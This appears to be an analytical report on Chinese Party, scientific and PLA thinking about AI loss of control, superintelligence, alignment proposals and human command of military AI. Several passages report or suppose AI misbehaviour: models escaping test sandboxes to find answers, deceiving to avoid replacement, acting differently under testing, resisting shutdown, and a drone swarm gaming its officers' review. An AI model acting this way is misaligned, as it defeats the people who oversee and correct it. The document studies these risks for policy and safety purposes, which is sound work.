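The starkest passage appeared two months later in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), Qing Yuan's *Qiushi* article on the practical challenges of global AI governance. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

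The 2024 drafters wrote about a future they couldn't rule out, whereas Qing Yuan starts from present evidence. Qing Yuan also writes about diverging goals rather than self-awareness, which is closer to how alignment researchers describe the problem. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers Qing Yuan's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

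The translation of 智能爆发 as "intelligence explosion" is less certain than English headlines suggest. In English, that is a technical term for AI improving AI, faster and faster. The usual Chinese equivalent is 智能爆炸, in which 爆炸 is the word for a bomb exploding. The columnist 余华莘 uses it in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (2026) for a period when automated researchers make ten years of progress in a year or less. 爆发 is the word for a volcanic eruption or the outbreak of a war, and some Chinese readers took Qing Yuan's phrase as a looser "burst" of intelligence, which could mean little more than the present boom.

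The context favours the technical meaning. In the article's preceding paragraph, Qing Yuan says that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution and that the usual evaluations can't predict the limits of their abilities. Goals that drift during rapid self-improvement are also the standard worry in the English literature. But Qing Yuan never explains how the explosion would happen, so the phrase is poor evidence that the Party has adopted a theory of it. The article warns about survival whichever meaning is intended.

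The sentence appears in a long list of risks, after faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms that might escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan cites these risks to argue that no country can manage them alone, then complains that a few rich countries hold 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of venture capital in the industry. Qing Yuan calls for international cooperation in which developing countries have a larger voice, and praises the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has set up in Shanghai.

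The article appeared on 16 November, two days before Asia-Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen. On the same day, Wan Zhe's *以人工智能合作共促亚太发展繁荣* (2026) listed loss of control among the risks that no economy in the region could escape by itself. A shared danger is a good argument for institutions that China hosts. That gives the Party a diplomatic motive for printing the warning, though officials may also believe it.

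### Strength comes from use

Qing Yuan opens the same article by saying that AI is reshaping the international balance of power. Other Party and state writers explain how, and few of their explanations depend on superhuman AI.

In June 2026 Yang Jianlei's essay in the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts*, part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), listed China's advantages as the world's largest electricity industry, a complete range of factories, millions of manufacturers who can try out new systems, huge amounts of data, and a state that can concentrate resources. The weaknesses Yang names are advanced chips, foreign-dominated software and a habit of following other countries' ideas. Yang insists that AI is a tool of production and not a second kind of mind. *让人工智能技术潜力更好转化为生产率增长* (2026), which *Qiushi*'s website published two days before the warning about survival, holds that AI's economic value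 will depend less and less on how fast its abilities grow and more on how well firms turn them into productivity.

The leadership has kept to this line since, and new opinions from the Central Committee and the State Council again stress using AI across the economy. *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026), the *Economic Daily*'s article on the opinions, reports 34.2 percent adoption in key uses among larger manufacturers and over 700 million users of generative AI. The military press takes a more competitive tone. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (2026), published in *PLA Daily* on 25 November, Zhang Xicheng wrote that the PLA had no choice but to strive for first place.

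The AI that is supposed to make China strong is mostly different from the AI that might escape. The first is a widely used tool, much of which already exists, while the second is a future system that has made a leap. A government could in principle promote the first and hold back the second.

Some Party theorists leave little room for seeing advanced AI as a danger. Zhang Min, a professor of Marxism at Jilin University, argued in *人工智能“技术自主性”的三重审思* (2026) that AI's apparent autonomy rests on aims and standards that people set. Three days later, *Qiushi* printed a warning that AI's goals could diverge from people's. A machine given a goal by people may pursue it in ways they never wanted, so both claims can be true and Zhang's premise is less reassuring than it seems.

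### The rejection of a slowdown

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, attacked the call as a "Cold War" tactic, and China rejected what it saw as fearmongering.

Whether the suspicion is reasonable depends on who would slow down. DeepSeek's founder puts China 12 to 18 months behind. If only American companies stopped for a year, Chinese ones could close most of that gap, so a one-sided pause would help China. If both sides stopped, the gap would remain, and China would have agreed to stay second. A joint pause that left American chip controls in place would be worse for China, which would give up time and get no hardware in return. Qing Yuan's complaint about repeated rounds of export controls suggests why Chinese writers expect unfavourable terms.

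Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, had given a more general answer in July, after two OpenAI models broke out of a security test. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they found a flaw in the barrier and broke into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for material from the test. Zhong compares them to a student who climbs out of an examination hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong accepts that loss of control is a real risk, but says the response must never be to refuse to develop or use AI, and that governance should speed up instead. Zhong blames the incident on America's market-led policy and its low regard for safety.

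Both parts of this argument are weak. Hardly anyone who wants slower frontier training is asking people to stop using AI, so Zhong rejects a proposal that Amodei didn't make. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the British AI Security Institute's test environment, which suggests that the fault lies in the technology at least as much as in American policy.

### Can both positions be right?

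Chinese institutions often write that AI might threaten human survival but that its development should continue as long as safety measures keep up. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote in a January 2026 report on AI safety governance that industry needs a "security core" inside the "development flywheel".

Qing Yuan argues in *Qiushi* that governance is not keeping up with AI, because international standards often take years to negotiate while the technology changes constantly. If a standard takes three years and a new generation of models arrives every six months, the standard is six generations behind when it takes effect. Combined with the belief that the next leap could endanger humanity, this provides most of the argument for slowing down. Qing Yuan instead proposes using AI itself to spot risks and speed up governance. That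 might work for deepfakes, but nobody has shown that it would work for a system whose abilities the usual evaluations can't predict.

Fan Yaolin, of a research centre under the industry ministry, discusses what kind of general AI people need in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (2026), an essay in *Guangming Daily*. Fan argues that those who race to beat benchmarks and those who call for a pause make the same mistake, because both argue about how capable AI should be. Fan would first ask whether people can observe, trace and restrain it. Fan also rejects building general AI first and adding guardrails afterwards, since a model may behave well only while it detects signs that it is being observed. Fan would allow deployment only if the architecture can be stably restrained. If no laboratory can yet meet that condition for its most capable systems, Fan's rule would amount to a pause on deploying them.

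The state's treatment of self-improving AI is better evidence of its beliefs than any essay, because officials who feared a sudden leap in AI would want to watch this research first. Yet Zhipu has publicly assigned most of its new money to it, and CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes a report titled "The Last AI Built by Humans" by people at leading universities and technology companies. The May guidelines regulate how agents behave but don't stop a laboratory from training a model to design its successor. Regulators may be watching in private, but on the public record, the warnings have changed the language of Chinese policy much more than what laboratories are allowed to do.

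### Su and Jia on the nuclear analogy

How much a country would lose by slowing down depends on whether AI is more like a nuclear weapon, which gives whoever gets it first a great deal of power at once, or like electricity, which benefits whoever uses it most widely. Zhu Songchun took the first view when he compared AGI to China's bomb programme. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue for a view much closer to the second in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*.

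They argue that a good analogy must match the underlying structure of two things, and that AI and nuclear technology are similar only on the surface: both could transform the world, both could cause a catastrophe, and both seem to need urgent control. People group the two because each stands out from the other technologies of its time, but that does not mean they work alike.

Su and Jia then describe how AI differs from nuclear technology. Nuclear technology came from secret, tightly controlled laboratories and has a few definite uses. AI grew through open research, and nobody can list its uses in advance, so it spreads as solar power does. With nuclear weapons, inspectors know what the danger is but may lack information about where it is. With AI, neither regulators nor developers can say in advance what the danger will be, which Su and Jia call "shared ignorance" (共同无知). A treaty can restrict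 uranium and plutonium, but AI depends on algorithms, data and chips, which call for many overlapping rules and many participants.

Su and Jia add that the comparison does harm by turning AI into a security matter, which discourages open research, and by drawing money away from technologies that might matter more later. They say it also casts China as the Soviet Union, although the Chinese and American economies depend on each other. They think some people choose the comparison deliberately, and accuse American hawks of using it to win support for a harder line on China. They prefer a mix of analogies, including the internet for how AI spreads, electricity for its range of uses, and food safety for how to regulate it.

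Their point about national power is persuasive for ordinary AI. Electricity took about 50 years to raise productivity substantially, so inventing a technology first doesn't guarantee the benefits. But their argument depends on people doing the inventing at a human pace. If AI could do research and improve itself, as Rong and Hu suppose in their best argument, an early lead might grow before anyone else caught up, and the first-mover view would become much more plausible again.

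The claim that AI spreads too easily to control is true of finished models whose parameters are public, because anyone can copy them, unlike a warhead. But training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of advanced chips that very few factories can make, so those chips are a bottleneck rather like enriched uranium. Su and Jia cite DeepSeek as proof that technological blockades fail, but DeepSeek's founder attributes nearly all of China's remaining gap to a lack of computing power, which suggests that the blockade has slowed Chinese AI without stopping it.

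"Shared ignorance" is their most useful idea, but it doesn't justify their calm. They want societies to learn to live with uncertainty, and they warn against concentrating discussion on superintelligence or doomsday. But an official who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent should plan for the average, about 5 percent. Not knowing which figure is right is no reason to act on the lower one, especially when the harm would be permanent.

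Su and Jia also noted that fear after events such as the Cuban missile crisis pushed governments into nuclear arms control, and that AI had produced no comparable crisis. The Hugging Face break-in was far smaller, but Zhong Yan's commentary shows that it made the danger easier for Party writers to discuss. Four days after the *Qiushi* article, Donald Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, although China's short record of their meeting adds little detail. Su and Jia distrust deals between two great powers because such deals leave everyone else out. Their objection is sound for the spread of open models, since any country can host a copy. But an agreement between the two countries whose companies train nearly all the largest models would cover most of the risk of a dangerous leap in frontier AI.

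## Chinese scientists and philosophers on controlling superintelligence

Chinese scientists have argued in print about machines escaping human control since at least 2015, but Party journals and official safety frameworks have covered the subject only recently. The scientists disagree about whether anyone should build a machine that surpasses people, how to make one safe, and whether the danger is close enough to worry about.

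### Whether to build it at all

In a two-page article for the China Computer Federation's magazine in January 2018, Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, argued that people should not pursue strong AI even if it were possible. By strong AI he meant a machine with a mind of its own and abilities beyond ours, and he thought such a machine would have no reason to go on serving people. He also wrote that mainstream researchers had never aimed at strong AI and that nobody knew how to build it.

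In 2018 researchers had little to give up by following this advice, since few of them were working on strong AI. By 2026 the founders of DeepSeek and Zhipu had made AGI their stated goal, so they would have to give up much more. The advice is also hard to apply, because Zhou's definition of strong AI depends on whether a machine has a mind, and nobody has a reliable test for that. A system with no inner experience could still be too capable to control, and the definition would not cover it.

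Huang Tiejun, of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, replied in the magazine's next issue. He had argued in 2015 that engineers could match the human brain by copying it, physically or in simulation. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three senior researchers, traces his views since then. In 2015 he hoped a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, though he wasn't sure whether it would be an angel or a devil. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. Two years later he said that nobody should blunt a spear for being too sharp, and that people should build stronger shields instead. The two positions are compatible, since a pause could give people time to build shields, but Huang's academy has produced little safety research.

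Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Comparing the two rates would require a common scale, and nobody knows how much safety should accompany a ten-point gain on a coding test. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. But its SafeWork-R1 model, which he presents as safe by design, went through much the same training as other reasoning models.

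### The 2021 list of risks and remedies

Huang also helped to write one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the technical side of the problem, with Gao Wen, who has briefed Xi Jinping on AI. Liu Yuqing, Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues (2021), in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, trace the risks of strong AI to three sources:

- **Opaque models.** People can't explain why the system does what it does.
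- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** The system may fail even if its goals are good.
- **Uncontrollable consciousness.** The system may form intentions of its own.

They would assess a system by its capability, its motivation and its behaviour. They divide the remedies by stage.

| Stage | Remedies |
| --- | --- |
| Research | Verify the theory, make models interpretable, strictly limit the system's basic values, standardise the technology |
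| Use | Prevent problems that people cause, select the system's motives, give it human values |

Most of this resembles what Western safety researchers were proposing at the time, and interpretability and reliability remain sensible goals. Giving the system human values is much harder. According to the essay on the three scientists, Liu and colleagues first suggest evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate rules and keep the ones that work best. They then say that recreating human values this way would be extremely difficult, and conclude that only a complete emulation of a human brain would do it.

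That conclusion undermines the plan because a working emulation of a human brain would itself be strong AI, so the safety measure could not be in place before strong AI existed. The emulation would also copy one person's values, including the bad ones.

### Why Zeng Yi distrusts human feedback

Zeng Yi runs a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Institute of Automation and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He set out his views on superintelligence in a *People's Daily* interview of 9 January 2026, which Huanqiu carried in full. China Daily published English excerpts in February in *Superintelligence development* (2026).

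In the interview, Zeng calls general AI an information-processing tool at or near the human level. Superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and be close to a living thing, with a consciousness of its own. Most of his argument works without the claim about consciousness:

1. Developers now align models mainly through human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely.
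2. People can't reliably rate the work of a system much more intelligent than they are.
3. A small error in its goals could become a catastrophe as its abilities grow.
4. So its good behaviour has to come from motives of its own, such as empathy and altruism, and not only from rules that people impose.

Zeng argues that the problem has already begun, citing studies in which language models used deception to avoid being replaced, or hid misconduct when they detected that they were being tested.

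The second step is true of only some tasks. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify line by line. A plan for an economy or a war cannot be checked this way, so people would mostly be rating how convincing it sounded.

One way developers have proposed around this is to have a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge an experiment in which GPT-4 recovered much of its ability when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. They object that a stronger model might deceive its supervisor, and that a real superintelligence might see no reason to keep learning from a weaker one.

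### Joint alignment

Their own proposal has an external part and an internal part. Externally, automated tools would look inside the system for values that differ from people's, explain what they find and correct it, while humans keep the final decision. Internally, the system would develop morals in stages, each building on the ones before:

1. It learns to perceive its own body, and the effects its actions have.
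2. It distinguishes itself from others.
3. It infers what others believe and want, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind.
4. It comes to feel others' situations as if they were its own.
5. From this it develops moral intuitions, and later moral reasoning.

Zeng and colleagues want to start while AI is still controllable, and compare the process to bringing up a child. They call the scheme "co-alignment" because people would have to change too, for example by respecting an AI's privacy and adapting their laws to it.

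Moral education and oversight are meant to compensate for each other's failures, but this works only if they fail for different reasons. If moral education has a 10 percent chance of failing and oversight misses one failure in ten, the chance of an undetected failure is 1 percent. But Zeng and colleagues point out that a system that understands people well can also deceive them well. If a superintelligence whose moral education had failed could fool its overseers nine times in ten, the chance of an undetected failure would be 9 percent, only slightly lower than the 10 percent chance without oversight.

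### The boy who broke the vat

Zeng's group tested a small version of the internal part in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The test scenario comes from a famous Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in.

Their agent moves around a small grid. It earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every step. It gets no points for saving anyone or leaving vats intact. It can smash any vat next to it. If it walks into a vat, it stays trapped until the round ends, so it can learn the effects of being trapped from its own experience.

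The agent also keeps a set of imaginary scorecards. Each one assigns random rewards to situations on the grid, and the agent estimates from experience how well it could do from each position. An agent that can move has a chance of reaching the good squares wherever they happen to be, whereas a trapped one doesn't. Averaged over many scorecards, being trapped therefore has a low value. Before it acts, the agent calculates two things:

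- **Damage (D)**: how much the action would lower the values on its own scorecards, compared with doing nothing.
- **Empathy (E)**: how much the action would raise the values if the agent stood where the other person is.

With R as the game's own reward, the agent learns to maximise

(R − αD + βE) / ((α + β)/2)

where α and β set how much damage and empathy count. Suppose both are 10, breaking a vat does damage of 1, and freeing a person is worth 3. Smashing an occupied vat then scores about (−10 + 30)/10 = 2, and smashing an empty one about −1. These numbers are invented, but they show why the agent should break a vat only when somebody is inside.

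The results mostly match. The table gives the share of trapped people the agent rescued by the end of training.

| Position of the trapped person | Game reward only | With damage term | With empathy term | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the way to the goal | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Off the route | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Off the route, among several vats | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

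The 98.7 percent was accidental, because the purely selfish agent smashed the vat to take a shortcut. When nobody was trapped, the full agent left 99.2 percent of the vats standing in the simplest layout but only 66.6 percent in a harder one, needlessly breaking about a third. The full agent worked about as well when Tong and colleagues rebuilt it with spiking neurons.

The experiment shows that an agent can infer from its own experience that someone else needs help. It doesn't show that an agent can develop its own morals, because the researchers wrote the empathy term and chose its weight, β. If β were zero, the same agent would walk past the child. The term also assumes that other people want what the agent would want, so the agent might "rescue" someone who had locked a door to hide from an attacker. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism doesn't depend on the agent understanding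 human morality.

### Why would it keep human values?

Even if the method worked at full scale, a superintelligence with real empathy and the ability to reason about ethics for itself might reach conclusions that people dislike. Zeng and colleagues concede this. They see no logical reason why a superintelligence would keep conventional human values, expect it to ask for rights such as privacy and dignity, and write that there is "no guarantee" it will live in harmony with people. They answer that it will have good reasons to do so if it and humans design their shared values together.

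What those reasons are is less clear. One candidate is mutual benefit. Two philosophers at Xiamen University, Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, in *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会*, draw on evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that a harmonious society of humans and intelligent machines is possible. A standard result from game theory shows what this would take. When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, and each would stop cooperating for good if the other cheated, cooperation is stable only if

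δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Here δ is how much a party values the next round relative to this one, T is what it gets by cheating once, R is what it gets from cooperating, and P is what it gets once cooperation has broken down. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ must be at least 0.5, which is easy to satisfy. But as a superintelligence came to need people less, it would do nearly as well without them, so its P would rise. If P rises to 2.9, δ must be at least 0.95, and if P rises above 3, the superintelligence does better without cooperation. Mutual benefit therefore becomes less reliable as the machine grows more powerful.

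Empathy avoids this weakness because it gives a reason to treat people well even when they have nothing to offer. But it doesn't guarantee that an AI would put people first. Many people feel for animals and still eat them. An AI with more consistent sympathies than ours might count a million copies of itself as a million minds and decide that their interests outweigh those of a small town.

Zeng could give a better reply. Parents would refuse a pill that would stop them caring about their children, because they care about them now. Similarly, a machine that truly cared about people would not want to remove that concern from itself, however intelligent it became. This argument supports the plan to start early, but it also means the first version of the concern has to be right, since the machine would protect a flawed version just as firmly. The argument also does not fit easily with joint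 alignment, in which the values of both sides are supposed to keep changing.

Zeng told *People's Daily* that it is better to slow down a little and make the foundations safe than to rush for quick results. His advice is more cautious than the Party commentaries that reject a slowdown.

### Yang Qingfeng's three ruptures

Zeng treats superintelligence as different in kind from today's AI. Yang Qingfeng, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, defends that idea on philosophical grounds in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025). The article appeared in *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学), one of the country's leading academic journals.

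Yang argues against the "continuity theory", which treats narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence as successive stages, each a better tool than the last. He compares AI's actual development to a rock that has cracks but hasn't split apart, and describes three ruptures.

- **Technical.** AI changes from a tool into an agent. Yang's example is RT-2, a robot-control model from Google DeepMind that could work out which object to use as a makeshift hammer, although its robot training had not covered this.
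- **Philosophical.** AI becomes a knower in its own right. A machine that learns directly from the physical world could have knowledge that rests on no human experience.
- **Ontological.** Human existence itself changes. Other Chinese philosophers, including Zhao Tingyang, call the effect of AI an "upgrade of existence", and Yang thinks superintelligence would bring a "leap", after which people share the world with another kind of subject.

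If Yang is right, what regulators learned from tools may not apply to a new kind of agent, which is the same problem they face with the sudden "leap" in the second safety framework.

### Could anyone observe a rupture?

Yang comes closest to an observable test with a thought experiment about switching the machine off. People owe a hammer no explanation when they throw it away, but a superintelligence facing shutdown might freeze in fear, copy itself elsewhere, or try to talk them out of it. The best outcome, in his view, would be a machine that took humanity as its highest purpose and switched itself off when asked, as a kind of self-sacrifice.

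A laboratory could run this test, but the result would be hard to interpret. The studies Zeng cites already found models deceiving people to avoid replacement, and hardly anyone considers those models superintelligent. Either the rupture happened without most people noticing, or resistance to shutdown isn't a sign of it. A system can also resist shutdown without fearing death, simply because being switched off would prevent it from completing its task, such as finishing a report.

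Sudden jumps in ability are also weak evidence, because steady progress can look like a jump on a task where an AI must get, say, all 20 steps right.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Someone who saw only the second column might conclude that there had been a sudden break, though the first column looks like ordinary improvement. Stronger evidence of a break would be a model whose behavior nobody could predict from earlier models on any reasonable measure. Researchers could look for this by publishing their forecasts before each new model arrives.

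The ontological rupture is even harder to detect. It concerns how people live, so it would show up in society rather than in the system, probably too late to serve as a warning. Yang describes the article as philosophical speculation about future possibilities and doesn't try to prove that superintelligence will arrive. That is a fair defence for a philosopher, but it leaves regulators with no way to tell whether a rupture has happened.

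### A contract with superintelligence

Yang and colleagues (2026) drew practical conclusions in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report that a Fudan team led by Yang released for the World AI Conference that July. They separate empirical risks, such as false information and misuse, from ontological ones, which change how people exist. They call the second kind "spherical", after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who thinks people become who they are inside shared spaces like a family or a nation. When a person and an AI form such a space, the danger develops within the relationship as the person's feelings and judgement change.

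Their main example is a 36-year-old American who became attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and later died by suicide, and whose father has sued Google. The case supports their concern about relationships with AI. But Gemini is a commercial chatbot, so the case also shows that ordinary AI can pose a risk they attribute only to superintelligence, despite the sharp break they claim exists between the two.

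The Fudan team wants humans and AI to live under a contract that both can revise. When an AI met a conflict between values, it would follow this procedure:

1. It monitors its own predictions. If they become much worse than those of a reference model, it takes this as a sign that the situation exceeds its ethical rules.
2. It marks contradictory commands as "both true and false". In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so one unresolved conflict could justify anything. A logic with four values (true, false, both and neither) keeps the damage contained.
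3. It suspends the decision and sends a plain-language account to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public.
4. The committee decides, and its ruling becomes a new rule for the system.

Waiting for a committee could be fatal in one of the team's own examples, where an AI has to break down a door to save someone inside but another rule forbids damaging property. The first step is also doubtful, because prediction errors measure how unfamiliar a situation is, not how morally serious it is. The alarm could go off because of an unusual dialect and might miss a monstrous order given in everyday language.

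Committees of this kind could still help with slow decisions by today's systems, such as hospital policies, but superintelligence raises different problems. The Fudan team would give it one vote on changes to the contract, equal to any person's. They reason that an unequal contract would be a command, which people would be too weak to enforce. They are right, but equal votes don't give people the power to enforce the contract either, and a superintelligence that could copy itself or persuade millions of voters would soon have more than one vote. Equal votes are also hard to reconcile with the team's promise that humans will keep the final decision.

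The team's advice on timing is more persuasive, though it is part of the theory Yang rejects. They retell an ancient story about the physician Bian Que, who warns a ruler of an illness in the skin, then the flesh, then the stomach. The ruler ignores each warning until the disease reaches the marrow and can no longer be treated. The lesson is to treat risks while they are small, but early treatment works in the story because the illness develops continuously.

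### Those who think the danger is remote

Many Chinese scholars have doubted that superintelligence deserves this much attention. Yang reports that some see it as science fiction or needless worry, and that few people discuss it as a political problem.

In June 2015, Wang Weilian, then a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in *奇点理论* whether the theory of a technological singularity was science or junk. He was responding to a blog post about superintelligence that had spread widely on WeChat in translation. He complained that its hand-drawn charts had no sources or real data behind them, and that it alarmed ordinary readers. His criticism of the evidence was fair, but a badly argued forecast can still come true, and AI has progressed much faster since 2015 than most sceptics expected.

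In *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？*, the philosopher Yuan Wei (2021) uses Marxist theory to argue that AI's benefits and risks both come from how people use it. This use depends on the mode of production, meaning who owns the technology and what they want from it. The theory explains quite well why competing companies might neglect safety, but it doesn't account for a machine that does something none of its users wanted, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test.

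Even before ChatGPT, Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor and a founder of AI research in China, called the risks of AI an immediate worry rather than a long-term one, and pointed to biased algorithms and faked videos. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines became as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that nobody could fully control how neural networks behave. Zhang also thinks that people would lose control of machines that surpassed them, so he disagrees with Zeng mainly about which problem to work on first. He is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, which gives him a reason to stress immediate risks.

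### The joint statements with foreign scientists

Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Zhang Yaqin founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and have met foreign colleagues there since October 2023. Each meeting has ended with a joint statement on precautions that scientists can support even if they disagree about superintelligence.

| Meeting | Main requests |
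| --- | --- |
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models, and at least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps to build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans between countries, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
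| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety checks before release, red lines that countries can verify, and systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Of the Beijing red lines, the one on self-improvement is the most demanding for Chinese companies. Alibaba can argue that its model's month of unsupervised experiments followed the rule because people had approved the project, but they had not approved each step.

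Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the London text in Chinese and English. The text is mostly about how people might misuse AI. The signatories expect groups with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They ask governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact, on danger thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. They also want identity checks for users of the most dangerous systems and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Loss of control appears only as one of the broader risks ahead.

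China and the United States both have reason to support this narrower agenda even if they don't believe in superintelligence, because both have hospitals and power grids to protect from criminals. Tests and release delays would also be useful later against a system that acted on its own.

The signatories ask for delays, which they consider especially important for models whose parameters are public, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Chinese companies release many of their best models this way, with Beijing's encouragement. Yao and Zhang have therefore endorsed a request that would hurt their own country's industry, which makes it hard to dismiss their signatures as diplomacy. But the signatories can't bind any government or company, and the London meeting produced recommendations, not an agreement between states.

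Such texts can easily change in translation. The English version warns that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

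## PLA authors on keeping AI under command

PLA authors who write about control usually ask who gives the orders, whereas Zeng Yi and Yang Qingfeng ask how people could live safely with a machine that has values of its own. In the PLA authors' view, a military controls its AI as long as a commander makes the final decision and answers for it. The machine may sort data, draft plans and screen options, but it has no authority. This restriction is partly political. According to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander*, even the paper on the virtual commander invokes the principle that "the Party commands the gun".

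A commander with full authority over a weapon can still have little influence on what it does, especially when there is no time to think.

### A swarm with thirty seconds to respond

Military writers classify human control by a person's place in the decision loop. A person *in* the loop must approve each action before the machine takes it. A person *on* the loop watches the machine act and can stop it. When people are *out of* the loop, the machine acts on earlier instructions and nobody can intervene. Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, finds the same three categories in *PLA Daily*. Its writers want commanders to delegate limited autonomy and keep the authority to intervene.

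Suppose a swarm of interceptor drones is guarding a warship. Its sensors detect eight objects 18 kilometres away, approaching at 600 metres a second, so they will arrive in 30 seconds. Seven are missiles and one is a friendly jet. An interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach its target, which leaves 20 seconds for decisions. An officer needs about five seconds to judge each object.

| Position of the officer | What the officer does | Result |
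| --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | Approves or refuses each shot | Judges four objects in time, so three or four missiles get through |
| On the loop | Watches and can cancel a shot | The swarm attacks all eight, and the jet survives only if the officer spots it in time |
| Out of the loop | Set the rules before the battle | The swarm attacks all eight, unless the rules exclude the jet |

The navy could also give the officer one button that approves all eight shots. The officer would then be in the loop for the defence of the ship as a whole but not for each shot, and would probably kill the pilot. Whether a person is "in the loop" therefore depends on what counts as one decision.

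PLA authors tend to favour broad orders of this kind. A contributor to PLA Daily (2023) wanted unmanned vehicles to keep formation and evade threats by themselves, and to carry out orders from a crewed vehicle with relative autonomy. The contributor thought existing unmanned vehicles were not autonomous enough for a fast and confusing battle.

### Three different worries

Chinese texts often use "loss of control" for problems that need different remedies. Takagi's list of the risks in *PLA Daily*, for instance, includes both malfunction and loss of human control.

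The most common worry is that the system will be faulty. The swarm might mistake the jet for a missile because its training data contained few jets flying that fast. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* describes Chinese experts who doubt that the PLA can develop trustworthy AI and who criticize its data, technical standards and testing methods. Lim found *PLA Daily* articles with similar concerns, including one about a model that might fire at secondary targets because its training data was skewed. Better data and testing would help, and so would giving an officer enough time to check.

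Commanders deferring to the machine is a different problem, because it can happen even when the machine works well. An officer who has seen a swarm make 500 correct decisions will probably approve the next one without checking it, so requiring human approval doesn't help. On New Year's Eve 2024, *PLA Daily* published a warning against relying too heavily on AI, according to a summary in Millennium Post's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025).

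The PLA may be especially prone to this. China uses wargames and predictive models to make up for its lack of combat experience, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025). An officer who learned about war from a simulation is unlikely to notice wrong assumptions in software built on the same ones.

The last worry is that a system might pursue aims of its own. A swarm rewarded for every interception might learn that officers cancel shots at targets it marks as doubtful, and so stop marking them. Testing might miss this if the system behaved differently when it detected a test, and the officer would see only the information the system selected. Rong and Hu raise this problem when they ask whether people could supervise an AGI that surpassed them, but most PLA writing on command concerns the other two worries.

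### Lim's count of *PLA Daily* articles

Writers in *PLA Daily* have long said that people must keep the final decision, and the claim is increasingly common. For a study published in August 2026, Lim collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and used Chinese keywords to select roughly 57,000 about AI, command or Party control. He then identified particular themes by searching for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a person the final decision or the responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

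| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles that affirm the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | |

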